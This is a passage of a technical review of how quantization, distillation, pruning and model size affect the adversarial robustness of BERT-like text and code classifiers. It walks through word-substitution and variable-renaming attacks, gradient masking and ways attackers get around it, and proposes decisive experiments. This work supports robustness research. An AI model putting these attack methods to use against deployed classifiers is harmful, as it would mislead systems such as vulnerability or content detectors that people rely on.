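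On SST-2, the quantized model correctly classified about 24% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled BERT, 10% of the particle-swarm examples and 53% of the PWWS examples. These percentages assume that it also correctly classified the examples on which the attack had failed against BERT. They aren't high for a transferred attack. PKD, a distilled student model tested by Guo and colleagues, correctly classified 56% of BERT's adversarial examples, although direct attacks fooled it more often than they fooled BERT.

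The PWWS result is harder to explain by rounding alone. With two labels, score shifts that go in either direction equally often can undo at most half of the successful attacks. The standard error is about 1.7 points, so the 53% could be above half by chance, but undoing even close to half would require shifts that are large compared with the examples' distance past the boundary. Perhaps rounding tends to push these scores back towards the correct label.

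A transferred attack would also undermine the comparison with adversarial training. If Neshaei and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained model directly but tested the quantized model on examples made for another model, the adversarially trained model faced a much harder test. They don't specify whether they attacked the adversarially trained model directly.

Experiments on images support the idea that distance from the boundary matters. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found that adversarial images transferred poorly between full-precision and quantized networks. One reason they give is that rounding can map the original and the altered value to the same number, which removes the effect of the attack. One of their attacks has a setting that controls how far an image is pushed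 past the boundary. Raising it improved transfer for most pairs of networks but made the changes to the images more visible.

### A query count that barely rose

The objection to the 2021 result is different, because Xu and colleagues seem to have run a separate search for each model. Their quantized model resisted far more attacks, but the average number of queries rose only from 89.6 to 91.6.

Failed attacks should take many queries, because the search goes through every eligible word. Successful attacks stop early. On MNLI, Jin and colleagues changed about 15% of the words in BERT's input, or fewer than two in an average sentence of 11 words. When they made the attack easier by removing the check on sentence similarity, after-attack accuracy on MNLI fell from 9.6% to 7.9% and the query count fell from 78 to 70.

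A rough calculation shows how far the reported count is from what one would expect. TextFooler spends about 13 queries per item before it tries any synonym, which leaves 76.6 for synonyms on the teacher. The attack failed on 9.6% of the items that the teacher had classified correctly. If a failed search takes twice as many synonym queries as a successful one, then successful searches took about 70 and failed ones about 140. For the quantized model, the attack failed on 49.8% of the items, so the average should have been

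$$13+0.498\times140+0.502\times70\approx118$$

For the average to be 91.6 instead, successful searches on the quantized model would have needed only about 18 synonym queries. That would mean quantization made half the items immune and the other half much easier to attack. The factor of two is an assumption, but a larger factor would increase the discrepancy. On SST-2 the query count rose from 81.2 to 86.4, closer to the 93 that the same assumption predicts.

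Xu and colleagues define the query number as the queries made "to complete the attack", which could mean that they averaged over successful attacks only. That would resolve the puzzle, and the count would then exclude the items on which the attack failed. Alternatively, the search may have queried the full-precision teacher, with only the finished texts run on the quantized model. But then the count should have been close to the teacher's, and the difference of 2.0 is large compared with the reported spread of 0.1 over three runs. A different selection of correctly classified items might explain that difference.

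A third explanation is a conjecture but fits more of the facts. Software that sets the activation scale at run time may compute a single scale for a whole batch of texts. If the attack submits all the replacements for a word together, the score of each one depends slightly on the others. The search could then stop, after a normal number of queries, at a text that fools the model only in that batch. If the evaluation later scored the text by itself, the scale would differ, the model might classify the text correctly, and the attack would count as a failure. Quantization-aware training usually fixes the activation scales by the end of training, so a model trained this way would show no such gain in robustness, and Xu and colleagues found none. Scoring every text individually throughout the attack would test this explanation.

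The two studies' results on SST-2 under TextFooler are similar, rising from 7.5% to 26.5% in one and from 6.0% to 27.0% in the other. Both could have measured the same real effect, but the results could also be similar because both scored texts on a slightly different model from the one the search had fooled.

### Rounding as regularization

Xu and colleagues attribute the robustness gain from rounding to a regularising effect that further fine-tuning undoes, the same explanation they gave for the smaller gain from head pruning. Neshaei and colleagues similarly suggest that lower precision makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input.

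Regularization normally constrains training and should improve a model's accuracy on new data, or at least not reduce it. Post-training quantization involves no training, and in Xu and colleagues' test it reduced accuracy on new MNLI data by 3.8 points. Quantization-aware training, by contrast, exposes the weights to rounding noise during training. If that noise regularized BERT enough to protect it, the model trained this way should be the robust one, but its after-attack accuracy was 6.8%.

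As with head pruning, the fine-tuned model is poor evidence for renewed overfitting because its accuracy on new data rose. Fine-tuning may have repaired the rounding errors that were disturbing the attack or its evaluation. The pairs of models in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* show that fine-tuning can also weaken BERT without any rounding.

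In Xu and colleagues' three MNLI comparisons, the models that lost more clean accuracy to quantization gained more under attack. Losses of 2.4, 3.4 and 3.8 points came with gains of 28.5, 30.1 and 32.1 points. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Neshaei and colleagues' DistilBERT gained 23 points on SST-2 without losing any clean accuracy.

### Gradient masking in image models

Researchers who study images have seen quantized networks appear robust before. Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of the loss $J$ to decide how to change each pixel. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

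$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel. Rounding is flat except where it jumps to the next value, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and an attacker learns nothing from the gradient of a network that rounds its activations. The attack fails even though there are nearby images that fool the network, which is known as gradient masking. Attackers can get around it by treating rounding as the identity when they compute gradients, as quantization-aware training does.

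In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) suspected two kinds of gradient masking in binary networks, whose weights and activations can take only two values. One kind came from unusually large scores and the other from gradients that change abruptly. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) reports that binary networks kept high accuracy even when the attack restarted from 20 random points. But standard checks showed that the gradients were masked, and the paper calls the robustness fake.

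Bernhard and colleagues compared attacks that use gradients with attacks that only query the model. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for networks trained with quantized weights and activations.

| Attack | What it uses | Full precision | 1 bit | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | gradient, one step | 12% | 66% | 18% |
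| Basic iterative method | gradient, many steps | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | gradient, with an optimizer | 3% | 11% | 5% |
| SPSA | queries, many random directions | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO | queries, one pixel value at a time | 0% | 56% | 73% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack reduces the 1-bit network's accuracy to 11%, although the network looks robust against the first two attacks. ZOO fails against the 4-bit network even though it uses no gradients, but SPSA, another query-only attack, fools that network every time. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that quantization offers no robust protection.

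ZOO fails because it estimates the gradient from tiny changes. It raises and lowers one pixel value by a small amount $h$ and divides the difference in the objective $g$ by $2h$:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{g(x+he_i)-g(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ selects pixel value $i$. Suppose a network rounds its activations to the nearest 0.01. A change from 0.2340 to 0.2342 disappears, so the estimated slope is zero. A change from 0.2349 to 0.2351 becomes a jump from 0.23 to 0.24, so the estimate is 50 times too large. When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights, ZOO succeeded on every image.

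Zero derivatives can't protect BERT from TextFooler, PWWS or the particle-swarm attack, because these attacks never compute a gradient or estimate one from tiny steps. They delete or replace whole words, which usually changes the activations by far more than one 8-bit rounding step.

Rounding could still have a milder effect on TextFooler by changing how it ranks words of little importance. The ranking matters a great deal when the number of changed words is fixed, as Jin and colleagues' test with randomly chosen words showed. In the ordinary attack, however, the search continues down the list until it succeeds or runs out of words, so a poor ranking should mostly add queries. Xu and colleagues measured almost no increase in queries.

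Some image experiments found that quantization makes networks easier to attack. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) treated rounding as the identity when computing gradients, so that the gradients stayed usable. With activations at 5 bits, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.7%, compared with 94.8% at full precision, but accuracy under the fast gradient sign method fell from 39.3% to 30.2%. At 4 bits it fell to 19.0%. Rounding removes a very small disturbance but can enlarge a bigger one by pushing a value into the next interval. Disturbances grow as they pass through the layers, so rounding in the later layers tends to enlarge them. Lin and colleagues then trained networks so that their layers don't amplify disturbances, and the quantized networks did slightly better than full-precision ones.

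*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest image counterpart to post-training quantization of BERT. Shen and colleagues rounded five trained ResNet-family networks to 8 bits. The strong Carlini-Wagner attack cut the smallest network's accuracy from 88.6% to 0% at full precision, but the quantized version kept 87.9% under both the weak and the strong attack. They attribute this difference to gradient masking. They also tested an attack that needs no gradient, which adds random black and white pixels. Under the stronger version, quantization raised accuracy by 13 points for the smallest network and 16 for the middle one, but lowered it by 2 to 6 points for the other three. The test set had fewer than 300 images, so the smaller differences could be noise.

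*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) repeats the warning about false security and adds that attackers can build examples on a full-precision copy and use them against the quantized model, often with more success than against a full-precision model. Bernhard and colleagues found weak transfer, which doesn't fit that claim. Either way, resistance to transferred examples doesn't protect a model that an attacker can query directly.

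### A recent test on models of DNA

The closest recent evidence on quantized encoders concerns genetic sequences. In *GenoArmory*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied TextFooler and BERT-Attack to DNABERT-2, a 117-million-parameter model that classifies DNA, and to the 2.5-billion-parameter Nucleotide Transformer. They rounded weights and activations to 8 bits, either in the ordinary way or with a method that first removes outliers to make rounding more accurate. The table shows attack success rates, so lower figures mean more resistance.

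| Model and attack | Full precision | Ordinary 8-bit | 8-bit without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, TextFooler | 92.4% | 19.9% | 21.3% |
| DNABERT-2, BERT-Attack | 96.2% | 59.5% | 64.7% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, TextFooler | 98.2% | 66.6% | 68.5% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, BERT-Attack | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The results resemble those for BERT, with large gains under TextFooler. But BERT-Attack still fools the quantized Nucleotide Transformer almost every time, so apparent robustness to one attack may not carry over to another. More accurate rounding also gives slightly less protection in three of the four comparisons, as expected if the apparent robustness comes from rounding error.

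Luo and colleagues suggest that quantization creates flat regions in the loss, and they cite Lin and colleagues, who nevertheless found ordinary quantization harmful. Luo and colleagues also suggest that quantization disrupts the importance scores that TextFooler needs, which would weaken the attack without making the model itself more robust. They don't say whether they reran the search on the quantized models, so the doubt about Neshaei and colleagues' results applies here too. For models that write code, *Smaller = Weaker?* reports that quantization improved robustness in many tests but reduced it in most of the tests on one dataset.

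### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would attack the original and the quantized model directly, with the same items, synonyms and query limit. It would then test each model on the examples that fooled the other. The three main explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Direct attack on the quantized model | Exchanged examples |
|---|---|---|
| The quantized model is more robust | succeeds less often than on the original | examples made against the quantized model usually fool the original; the reverse is less common |
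| The gain comes from reusing old examples | succeeds about as often as on the original | each model resists a similar share of the other's examples |
| Rounding disrupts the search | succeeds less often than on the original | examples made against the original fool the quantized model more often than the direct attack does |

The researchers should include only items that both models classify correctly, score each text individually, and report query counts separately for successful and failed attacks. They should also continue some searches past the point where the label first changes, until the original model gives the wrong answer with, say, 90% confidence. If the quantized model's advantage disappears on these stronger examples, the earlier ones had only just crossed the original model's decision boundary.

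Rounding the weights and activations separately would narrow down the cause. A version with 8-bit weights and full-precision activations has no scale that changes from batch to batch. If it resists direct attacks as well as the fully quantized model, the gain comes from the changed weights. If it is as easy to attack as the original, the rounded activations are responsible, and examples found against this version could be used to attack the fully quantized model without relying on its noisy probabilities.

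## BERT models of different sizes under the same test

Xu and colleagues showed that training affects the robustness of six-layer models of the same size, but their comparison can't measure the effect of size. If robustness depended mainly on size, it should fall steadily from BERT-large, with 24 layers and 340 million parameters, to the smallest official BERT, with two layers and 4.4 million.

### Text from a different source

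Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, used seven datasets to train models on text from one source and test them on text from the same source and from another. For example, a model might be trained on short reviews by film critics (SST-2) and tested on long reviews by ordinary viewers (IMDB), or trained on reviews of American restaurants and tested on reviews of Japanese ones. This tests robustness to changed data rather than to deliberate attacks, since nobody searched for texts that would make a model fail. Unlike HANS, the test sets don't target a particular shortcut.

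Each cell below shows the score on the training source and then on the other source. ReCoRD is a reading-comprehension task on news articles, scored by the share of answers that match exactly. The RoBERTa model is the large version.

| Training source, other source | DistilBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, IMDB | | 91.9, 87.5 | 93.6, 88.3 | 95.6, 92.8 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | | 91.8, 87.6 | 92.9, 88.6 | 94.3, 91.0 |
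| ReCoRD: CNN, Daily Mail | 45.0, 34.8 | 53.2, 46.7 | 67.2, 59.8 | 71.5, 72.2 |
| ReCoRD: Daily Mail, CNN | 36.7, 43.9 | 48.2, 51.8 | 61.2, 65.5 | 73.0, 73.0 |
| MNLI: telephone, letters | 77.5, 75.6 | 81.4, 82.3 | 84.0, 85.1 | 89.6, 90.0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust, because BERT-large's score drops about as much as BERT-base's when the source changes. They found the same for different sizes of ALBERT, a BERT variant that reuses one set of weights in all its layers. But they measure robustness by the size of this drop, and BERT-large still scores higher than BERT-base on the new source in every row of the table.

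They also conclude that distillation can reduce robustness. When the source of the test questions changes from CNN to the Daily Mail, DistilBERT loses 10.2 points and BERT-base loses 6.6. However, Daily Mail questions seem to be harder, since DistilBERT and both BERT models score lower on them even after training on the Daily Mail. A fairer comparison keeps the test questions the same and changes the training source, and the extra loss from distillation then almost disappears. On Daily Mail questions, training on CNN instead of the Daily Mail lowers DistilBERT's score by 1.9 points and BERT-base's by 1.5. On CNN questions, training on the Daily Mail instead of CNN lowers DistilBERT's score by 1.1 points and BERT-base's by 1.4.

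DistilBERT doesn't lose more than BERT-base on the restaurant reviews either. On average over the 12 combinations of cuisines, DistilBERT gains 0.6 points on the new cuisine, while BERT-base loses 0.8. On MNLI, DistilBERT loses 1.9 points on letters, while BERT-base gains 0.9. But no model was trained on letters, so the same check isn't possible there.

DistilBERT is clearly worse than the larger BERT models at a different task, recognising text that doesn't come from the training source. Hendrycks and colleagues set each film-review classifier's confidence threshold to catch 95% of texts from other sources, then counted the genuine reviews it wrongly flagged. DistilBERT flagged 42.5% of genuine reviews, BERT-base 33.0% and BERT-large 30.5%. RoBERTa, the best model in the table above, flagged 43.0%.

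Their third conclusion is that more diverse pretraining data helps. RoBERTa is about as large as BERT-large but was pretrained on a larger and more varied body of text. It loses 2.8 points from SST-2 to IMDB, compared with 5.3 for BERT-large. On a sentence-similarity task, its correlation falls by about 6 points on average across four changes of source, compared with 11 for BERT-large and 8 for BERT-base. RoBERTa's pretraining differs in other ways too, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of diversity. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, since older models built on GloVe word vectors were much less robust, although GloVe was trained on 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

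### Six models under BERT-Attack

Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024), in *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, fine-tuned six models on IMDB and tested them with a deliberate attack, BERT-Attack, on 1,000 test reviews. The last column is the attack success rate.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 340 million | 94.4% | 56.4% | 40.3% |
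| BERT-base | 12 | 110 million | 91.3% | 22.0% | 75.9% |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 66 million | 92.2% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 41.7 million | 90.7% | 31.4% | 65.4% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 11.3 million | 88.9% | 24.6% | 72.3% |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 4.4 million | 85.1% | 11.0% | 87.1% |

BERT-large loses the least accuracy under attack and BERT-tiny the most, and Rai and colleagues conclude that compressed models are more vulnerable than the large model they replace. Differences in clean accuracy explain little of this gap. If the attack had succeeded only as often against BERT-tiny as against BERT-medium, BERT-tiny's accuracy under attack would have been 29.5%.

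The order doesn't follow size, though. BERT-base is the second-largest model but the second most fragile, less robust than even BERT-mini, which has a tenth of its parameters. The other five models are in order of size.

BERT-base also supplies the replacement words for all six targets in this attack, through its masked-word predictions. The search probably ran against each model separately, with only the candidate words coming from BERT-base. If Rai and colleagues had instead found the adversarial reviews by attacking BERT-base and then reused them on the other models, BERT-base would be at a disadvantage. But BERT-tiny's 11.0% would then be hard to explain, because BERT-tiny would have had to fail on nearly all the reviews that fooled BERT-base and on about half of the rest.

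Even so, the source of the candidates can matter. In *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) attacked a small news classifier with candidates from two models. The success rate was 83.1% with candidates from BERT-base and 90.1% with candidates from RoBERTa-large. BERT-base's candidates may suit some targets better than others, and BERT-large might lose part of its lead against a stronger source. Repeating the attack with BERT-large as the source would test this.

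With 1,000 reviews, the standard error of each after-attack figure is 1 to 1.6 points. Sampling error could therefore explain the 3.0-point gap between DistilBERT and BERT-medium, but not the 34-point gap between BERT-large and BERT-base. The standard error doesn't cover differences between training runs, and Rai and colleagues report no repeat runs. McCoy and colleagues showed that copies of BERT-base with nearly the same clean accuracy can score very differently on HANS. Some of the 34-point gap could therefore come from an unusually fragile copy of BERT-base or an unusually robust copy of BERT-large.

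*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) later compared the same two sizes and found no such gap. The study attacked classifiers of biased and hateful text with TextFooler and with A2T, which uses gradients to choose which words to change. Averaged over three datasets, the attacks succeeded on 46.5% of BERT-base's correct answers and 49.2% of BERT-large's. (The paper's text describes the rate as falling with size in BERT, but its table contradicts this.) When the models had first trained on a related dataset, the rates were 53.0% for BERT-base and 50.8% for BERT-large. Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned on only 600 examples, and without the extra training BERT-large had the lower clean accuracy on all three datasets, so it may not have learned the task properly. Still, because one study found a 35-point advantage and the other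 found none, they give little support for a general effect of size.

The six models in Rai and colleagues' study also differ in how they were made. The paper describes the four smallest as distilled from the original BERT, but only DistilBERT was. Turc, Chang and colleagues pretrained BERT-medium, BERT-mini and BERT-tiny in the ordinary way, without a teacher, for *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019). BERT-tiny is therefore a different model from Jiao and colleagues' TinyBERT. None of the five smaller models is a compressed BERT-large, so the study compares members of a model family more than it tests compression.

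### Small BERT models pretrained alike

This makes the three smallest models the most useful part of the table. They had the same kind of pretraining on the same kind of text and differ mainly in size. Their after-attack accuracy falls from 31.4% to 24.6% to 11.0%, and each drop is more than three standard errors.

Ni and colleagues attacked the same three models and BERT-small (29.1 million parameters) on the Emotion tweets. Their attack doesn't work down a fixed ranking of words as TextFooler does:

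1. Add one word to the set of changed words, or restore one, at random. The odds depend on how much each word influences the classifier.
2. Draw the replacement from words that both a masked language model and the HowNet dictionary suggest.
3. Accept or reject the new text at random, favouring texts that keep the original meaning and lower the probability of the correct label.
4. After up to 1,000 rounds, take the successful text closest in meaning to the original. A second procedure restores any words that didn't need changing.

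| Model | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| BERT-mini | 9.2% (probably a misprint) | 6.2% |
| BERT-small | 98.4% | 6.8% |
| BERT-medium | 97.5% | 7.0% |

The larger models are again harder to fool, but the attack succeeds almost every time at every size. In a text of 19 words, 5.7% is 1.1 words and 7.0% is 1.3. The direction of the effect agrees with Rai and colleagues' result, but its size is impossible to judge when the attack's success rate is so close to 100%.

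*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) also reports that robustness rises with size, from BERT-tiny to BERT-large, on questions about Wikipedia passages. Its figures are too doubtful to count as support. The partial-credit scores are lower than the exact-match scores, which shouldn't be possible if both use the same scale, and BERT-medium's results are identical to those for BERT-base elsewhere in the paper. The paper also omits clean scores for most of the sizes.

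### A threshold on HANS

The small BERT models behave differently when tested on examples where a shortcut fails. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned all of them on MNLI, using both Hugging Face's training program and their own, and tested them on HANS. They averaged the scores over 3 to 16 runs.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI / HANS, Hugging Face program | MNLI / HANS, own program |
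|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 64.5% / 50.0% | 67.4% / 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 72.3% / 51.0% | 76.3% / 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 76.5% / 50.4% | 78.4% / 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 79.6% / 51.0% | 80.0% / 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.7% / 54.0% | 84.0% / 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.9% / 72.0% | 86.5% / 77.8% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83.1% / 66.6% | 84.2% / 69.2% |
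| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% / 73.1% | 87.5% / 77.7% |

Accuracy on MNLI rises with each increase in model size, but accuracy on HANS stays near 50%, the level of random guessing, for models smaller than BERT-base. The six-layer BERT that Du and colleagues pretrained without a teacher fits this pattern, scoring 52.2% on HANS. Because these small models already score near chance, HANS can't be used to compare their robustness.

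Parameter count doesn't set the threshold, however. ALBERT-base has slightly fewer parameters than BERT-mini but scores 16 to 17 points higher. ALBERT reuses its weights, so it can have the depth and width of a much larger model, which may explain its higher score. RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large with about a third of the parameters. BERT-base gains 15 points on HANS from a change of training program alone, with almost the same MNLI accuracy.

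Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, argue that larger models and longer fine-tuning reduce reliance on word overlap. They fine-tuned each model six times and report medians on the third of HANS where the second sentence rearranges words from the first. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Model after six epochs | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Average |
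|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 97.6% | 2.7% | 50.2% |
| BERT-mini | 63.7% | 35.3% | 49.5% |
| BERT-medium | 70.8% | 33.7% | 52.3% |
| BERT-base | 62.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87.4% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the difference between the first two columns. A perfect score is zero, which a model would also get by guessing at random. BERT-mini scores better than BERT-medium (28.4 points against 37.1), but it can't tell true entailments from the others. It answers "entailment" for 63.7% of the true entailments and 64.7% of the others.

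The same problem affects the result about longer training. Between the first and the sixth epoch, BERT-base's average accuracy rises only from 50.5% to 52.8%, even though its difference shrinks from 93.7 to 18.5 points. BERT-large's average accuracy improves much more, from 59.4% to 75.3%. On these pairs, longer training seems to help mainly the models that are large enough or well enough pretrained.

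### Other families and newer models

Results from other models are also mixed. *EFSG* (2020), which describes an attack that evolves whole sentences, reports that sentences from an earlier search fooled BERT-large 84% of the time on CoLA, the grammar task, but RoBERTa-base only 48%. Those sentences were not made for RoBERTa, which also splits text into different units than BERT does, so part of its advantage may come from the attack transferring poorly.

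*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) compared BERT with Google's 2- and 7-billion-parameter Gemma models on detecting unreliable text. BERT was the hardest to attack on all but one task. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger classifiers based on Pythia, a family of generative models, took more attack steps to fool, but the number was about the same across sizes of Qwen2.5.

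Two other papers also report different effects of model size on robustness. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested search models based on Qwen3, and attack success on one dataset fell from 25.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% at 8 billion. It cites earlier work on BERT-like search models in which robustness tended to improve with size, though not always steadily. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that score the quality of answers, and the 3-billion-parameter version was generally more robust than both the 1-billion and the 8-billion versions.

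Two existing families of encoders like BERT would allow a cleaner test. The 24 models by Turc and colleagues vary depth and width separately, so researchers could directly attack, for example, a 12-layer model with 17.6 million parameters and a four-layer one with 29.1 million, and compare the results. The Ettin encoders in *Seq vs Seq* (2025) range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a word-substitution attack on the full range of either family.

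## Compressed code models attacked by renaming variables

Synonym replacement sometimes changes the correct answer. Programs allow a cleaner test because the meaning of a variable's name doesn't affect how the program runs. If an attacker renames a local variable everywhere it occurs, and the new name doesn't clash with another, the program's behaviour provably stays the same. A model that detects security flaws should therefore give the same answer before and after the renaming.

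Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, used renaming attacks to compare distilled, pruned and quantized code models in a single experimental design. In one example, an attack on a vulnerability detector renames `param` to `escapeHtml` and `serialVersionUID` to `a56565`, and the model's answer changes from correct to incorrect. Programmers say "escape HTML" to mean making web input harmless, so the model may have treated the new name as a sign of safety. The example also breaks the rule about local variables. Java looks up a field called `serialVersionUID` by name when it stores objects, so renaming it can change the program's behaviour, though probably not whether the program is vulnerable.

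### Models, tasks and attacks

CodeBERT has 12 layers, like BERT-base, and 125 million parameters. CodeGPT generates text from left to right, and PLBART combines an encoder with a text generator. Awal and colleagues fine-tuned all three on Java code for clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code are equivalent), vulnerability detection (deciding whether a program has a security flaw), and code summarization (describing a function in words).

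Pruning set the smallest weights to zero in one step, without retraining. Quantization rounded the fine-tuned models to 8 bits, with activations calibrated on validation data. Distillation used Compressor, a program that searches for a small architecture and then trains it on the teacher's probabilities. Compressor supports only encoder models and classification tasks, so the distillation results cover only CodeBERT on two tasks.

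Pruning and quantization produce several candidate models, and Awal and colleagues chose the one with the best trade-off between compression and accuracy, allowing an accuracy drop of at most 5%. For CodeBERT, this meant pruning to 45% sparsity on clone detection and 40% on the other tasks. Attack success rates are easy to compare because the compressed versions of CodeBERT were about as accurate as the original. They had 93 to 96% accuracy on clone detection, compared with 96% for the original, and all versions reached 98% on vulnerability detection.

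All four attacks query the model and change only names:

- ALERT takes replacement names from a language model's masked-word predictions, so that they look natural, and searches for the best combination with greedy and genetic algorithms, as *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) describes.
- BeamAttack groups names by the statements they occur in and gives priority to those most likely to change the answer. (It is not the text attack of the same name.)
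- MHM proposes new names over up to 100 rounds and accepts or rejects them by Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a randomised search.
- WIR-Random ranks names by their effect on the model's probabilities and replaces them one by one with randomly chosen names.

### Results for CodeBERT

The table shows attack success rates on up to 4,000 test items per task. It includes both figures where the paper gives two that differ by more than 0.1 points.

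| Task and attack | Original | Pruned | Quantized | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, ALERT | 15.9% | 16.8% or 17.7% | 9.7% | 97.1% |
| Clones, BeamAttack | 20.5% | 21.1% or 15.8% | 8.2% | 95.3% |
| Clones, MHM | 24.1% or 34.1% | 35.5% or 48.7% | 33.4% | 95.1% or 95.7% |
| Clones, WIR-Random | 22.0% or 32.0% | 37.5% or 38.2% | 29.5% | 95.7% |
| Vulnerabilities, ALERT | 7.6% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 56.9% |
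| Vulnerabilities, BeamAttack | 7.0% | 15.8% | 44.1% or 44.8% | 55.0% |
| Vulnerabilities, MHM | 47.6% or 67.6% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 83.8% |
| Vulnerabilities, WIR-Random | 40.9% or 50.9% | 58.2% | 44.1% | 72.2% |

The distilled model is by far the most fragile. It matches the original's 96% clean accuracy on clone detection, but under the ALERT attack its accuracy falls to about 3%, compared with about 81% for the original. Even randomly chosen variable names make it misclassify code almost every time. Distilled text classifiers lost much less robustness relative to their teachers.

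Under ALERT and BeamAttack, quantization made CodeBERT more robust on clone detection but less robust on vulnerability detection. It also protected the other two models against ALERT on clone detection, lowering the attack's success rate from 17.9% to 11.3% for CodeGPT and from 12.0% to 5.7% for PLBART. Only CodeBERT had a large loss on vulnerability detection, where ALERT's success rate went from 7.6% to 7.3% for CodeGPT and from 10.9% to 12.3% for PLBART. The loss may therefore be due to something about this particular CodeBERT.

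The gain on clone detection raises a doubt similar to the one about quantized BERT. BeamAttack failed on about 92% of the quantized model's items but made only 200 queries on average. Against the pruned model, it failed on 79% and made 867. Failed searches should usually take more queries. The successful attacks on the quantized model also changed only 2% of the names, compared with 10% for the original. Perhaps rounding makes BeamAttack stop early unless it succeeds almost immediately. ALERT doesn't show this pattern, since it made more queries against the quantized model (845) than against the pruned one (519).

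### Conflicting baselines

Awal and colleagues report that compressed models had a lower attack success rate than their originals in 12% of 36 comparisons for pruning, 22% of 36 for quantization and none of 8 for distillation.

These counts depend on inconsistent baselines. The paper prints the original models' success rates twice, beside the pruned models and beside the quantized ones. Seven of the 36 pairs disagree, six by exactly 10.0 points and one by exactly 20.0, and the higher figure is always beside the pruned model. Separate runs are unlikely to differ by such round numbers, so these are probably typing errors. Readers could check them against the raw results in the replication package.

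The choice of baselines matters most for quantization. With the baselines printed beside the quantized models, quantization wins 8 of 36 comparisons, which matches the reported 22%. With the other baselines, it wins 15. Pruning wins 4 or 3 comparisons, depending on the baselines, and distillation wins none with either set.

Some of the pruned results are doubtful too. In one figure, the first three success rates for pruned CodeBERT on clone detection are identical to those on vulnerability detection. A second figure gives different values, which are more likely to be correct and are listed first in the table above. With those values, pruning comes out ahead in one fewer comparison.

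Code summarization is a poor test of robustness for other reasons. The attack counts as successful when the new summary's BLEU-4 score, which measures how many sequences of up to four words it shares with a reference summary, falls to zero. Variable names carry information that a good summary may need, so a summary can reasonably change when the names do. Some compressed models also started with scores much closer to zero. Quantization lowered CodeBERT's score by a fifth, from 18.8 to 14.8, so the 5% limit must have meant five points here rather than 5% of the original score.

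If summarization is excluded, quantized models do better than one set of baselines in 7 of 24 comparisons and better than the other set in 14. The evidence that quantization generally makes code classifiers less robust is therefore poor. The evidence that this distilled model is less robust is much stronger, because its deficits are far larger than the errors in the baselines.

### Size, architecture and training

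Awal and colleagues compare two versions of CodeBERT, a quantized one (232 MB) and a distilled one (22 MB), and conclude that smaller models are less robust. But the quantized model keeps all of CodeBERT's weights at lower precision, while the distilled model has a different architecture and newly trained weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

At 32 bits per parameter, the 22 MB distilled model has about 5.5 million parameters. Awal and colleagues kept CodeBERT's vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, so each piece can have a vector of at most about 110 numbers, compared with 768 in CodeBERT. Most of the parameters probably went into these vectors, leaving unusually few for the layers that process the code.

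The size comparison leaves out the pruned models because scattered zeros don't shrink the file. The pruned models' files are as large as the originals', yet ALERT succeeded about twice as often against the pruned models on vulnerability detection in all three cases, so a smaller file can't be the reason for the higher success rate.

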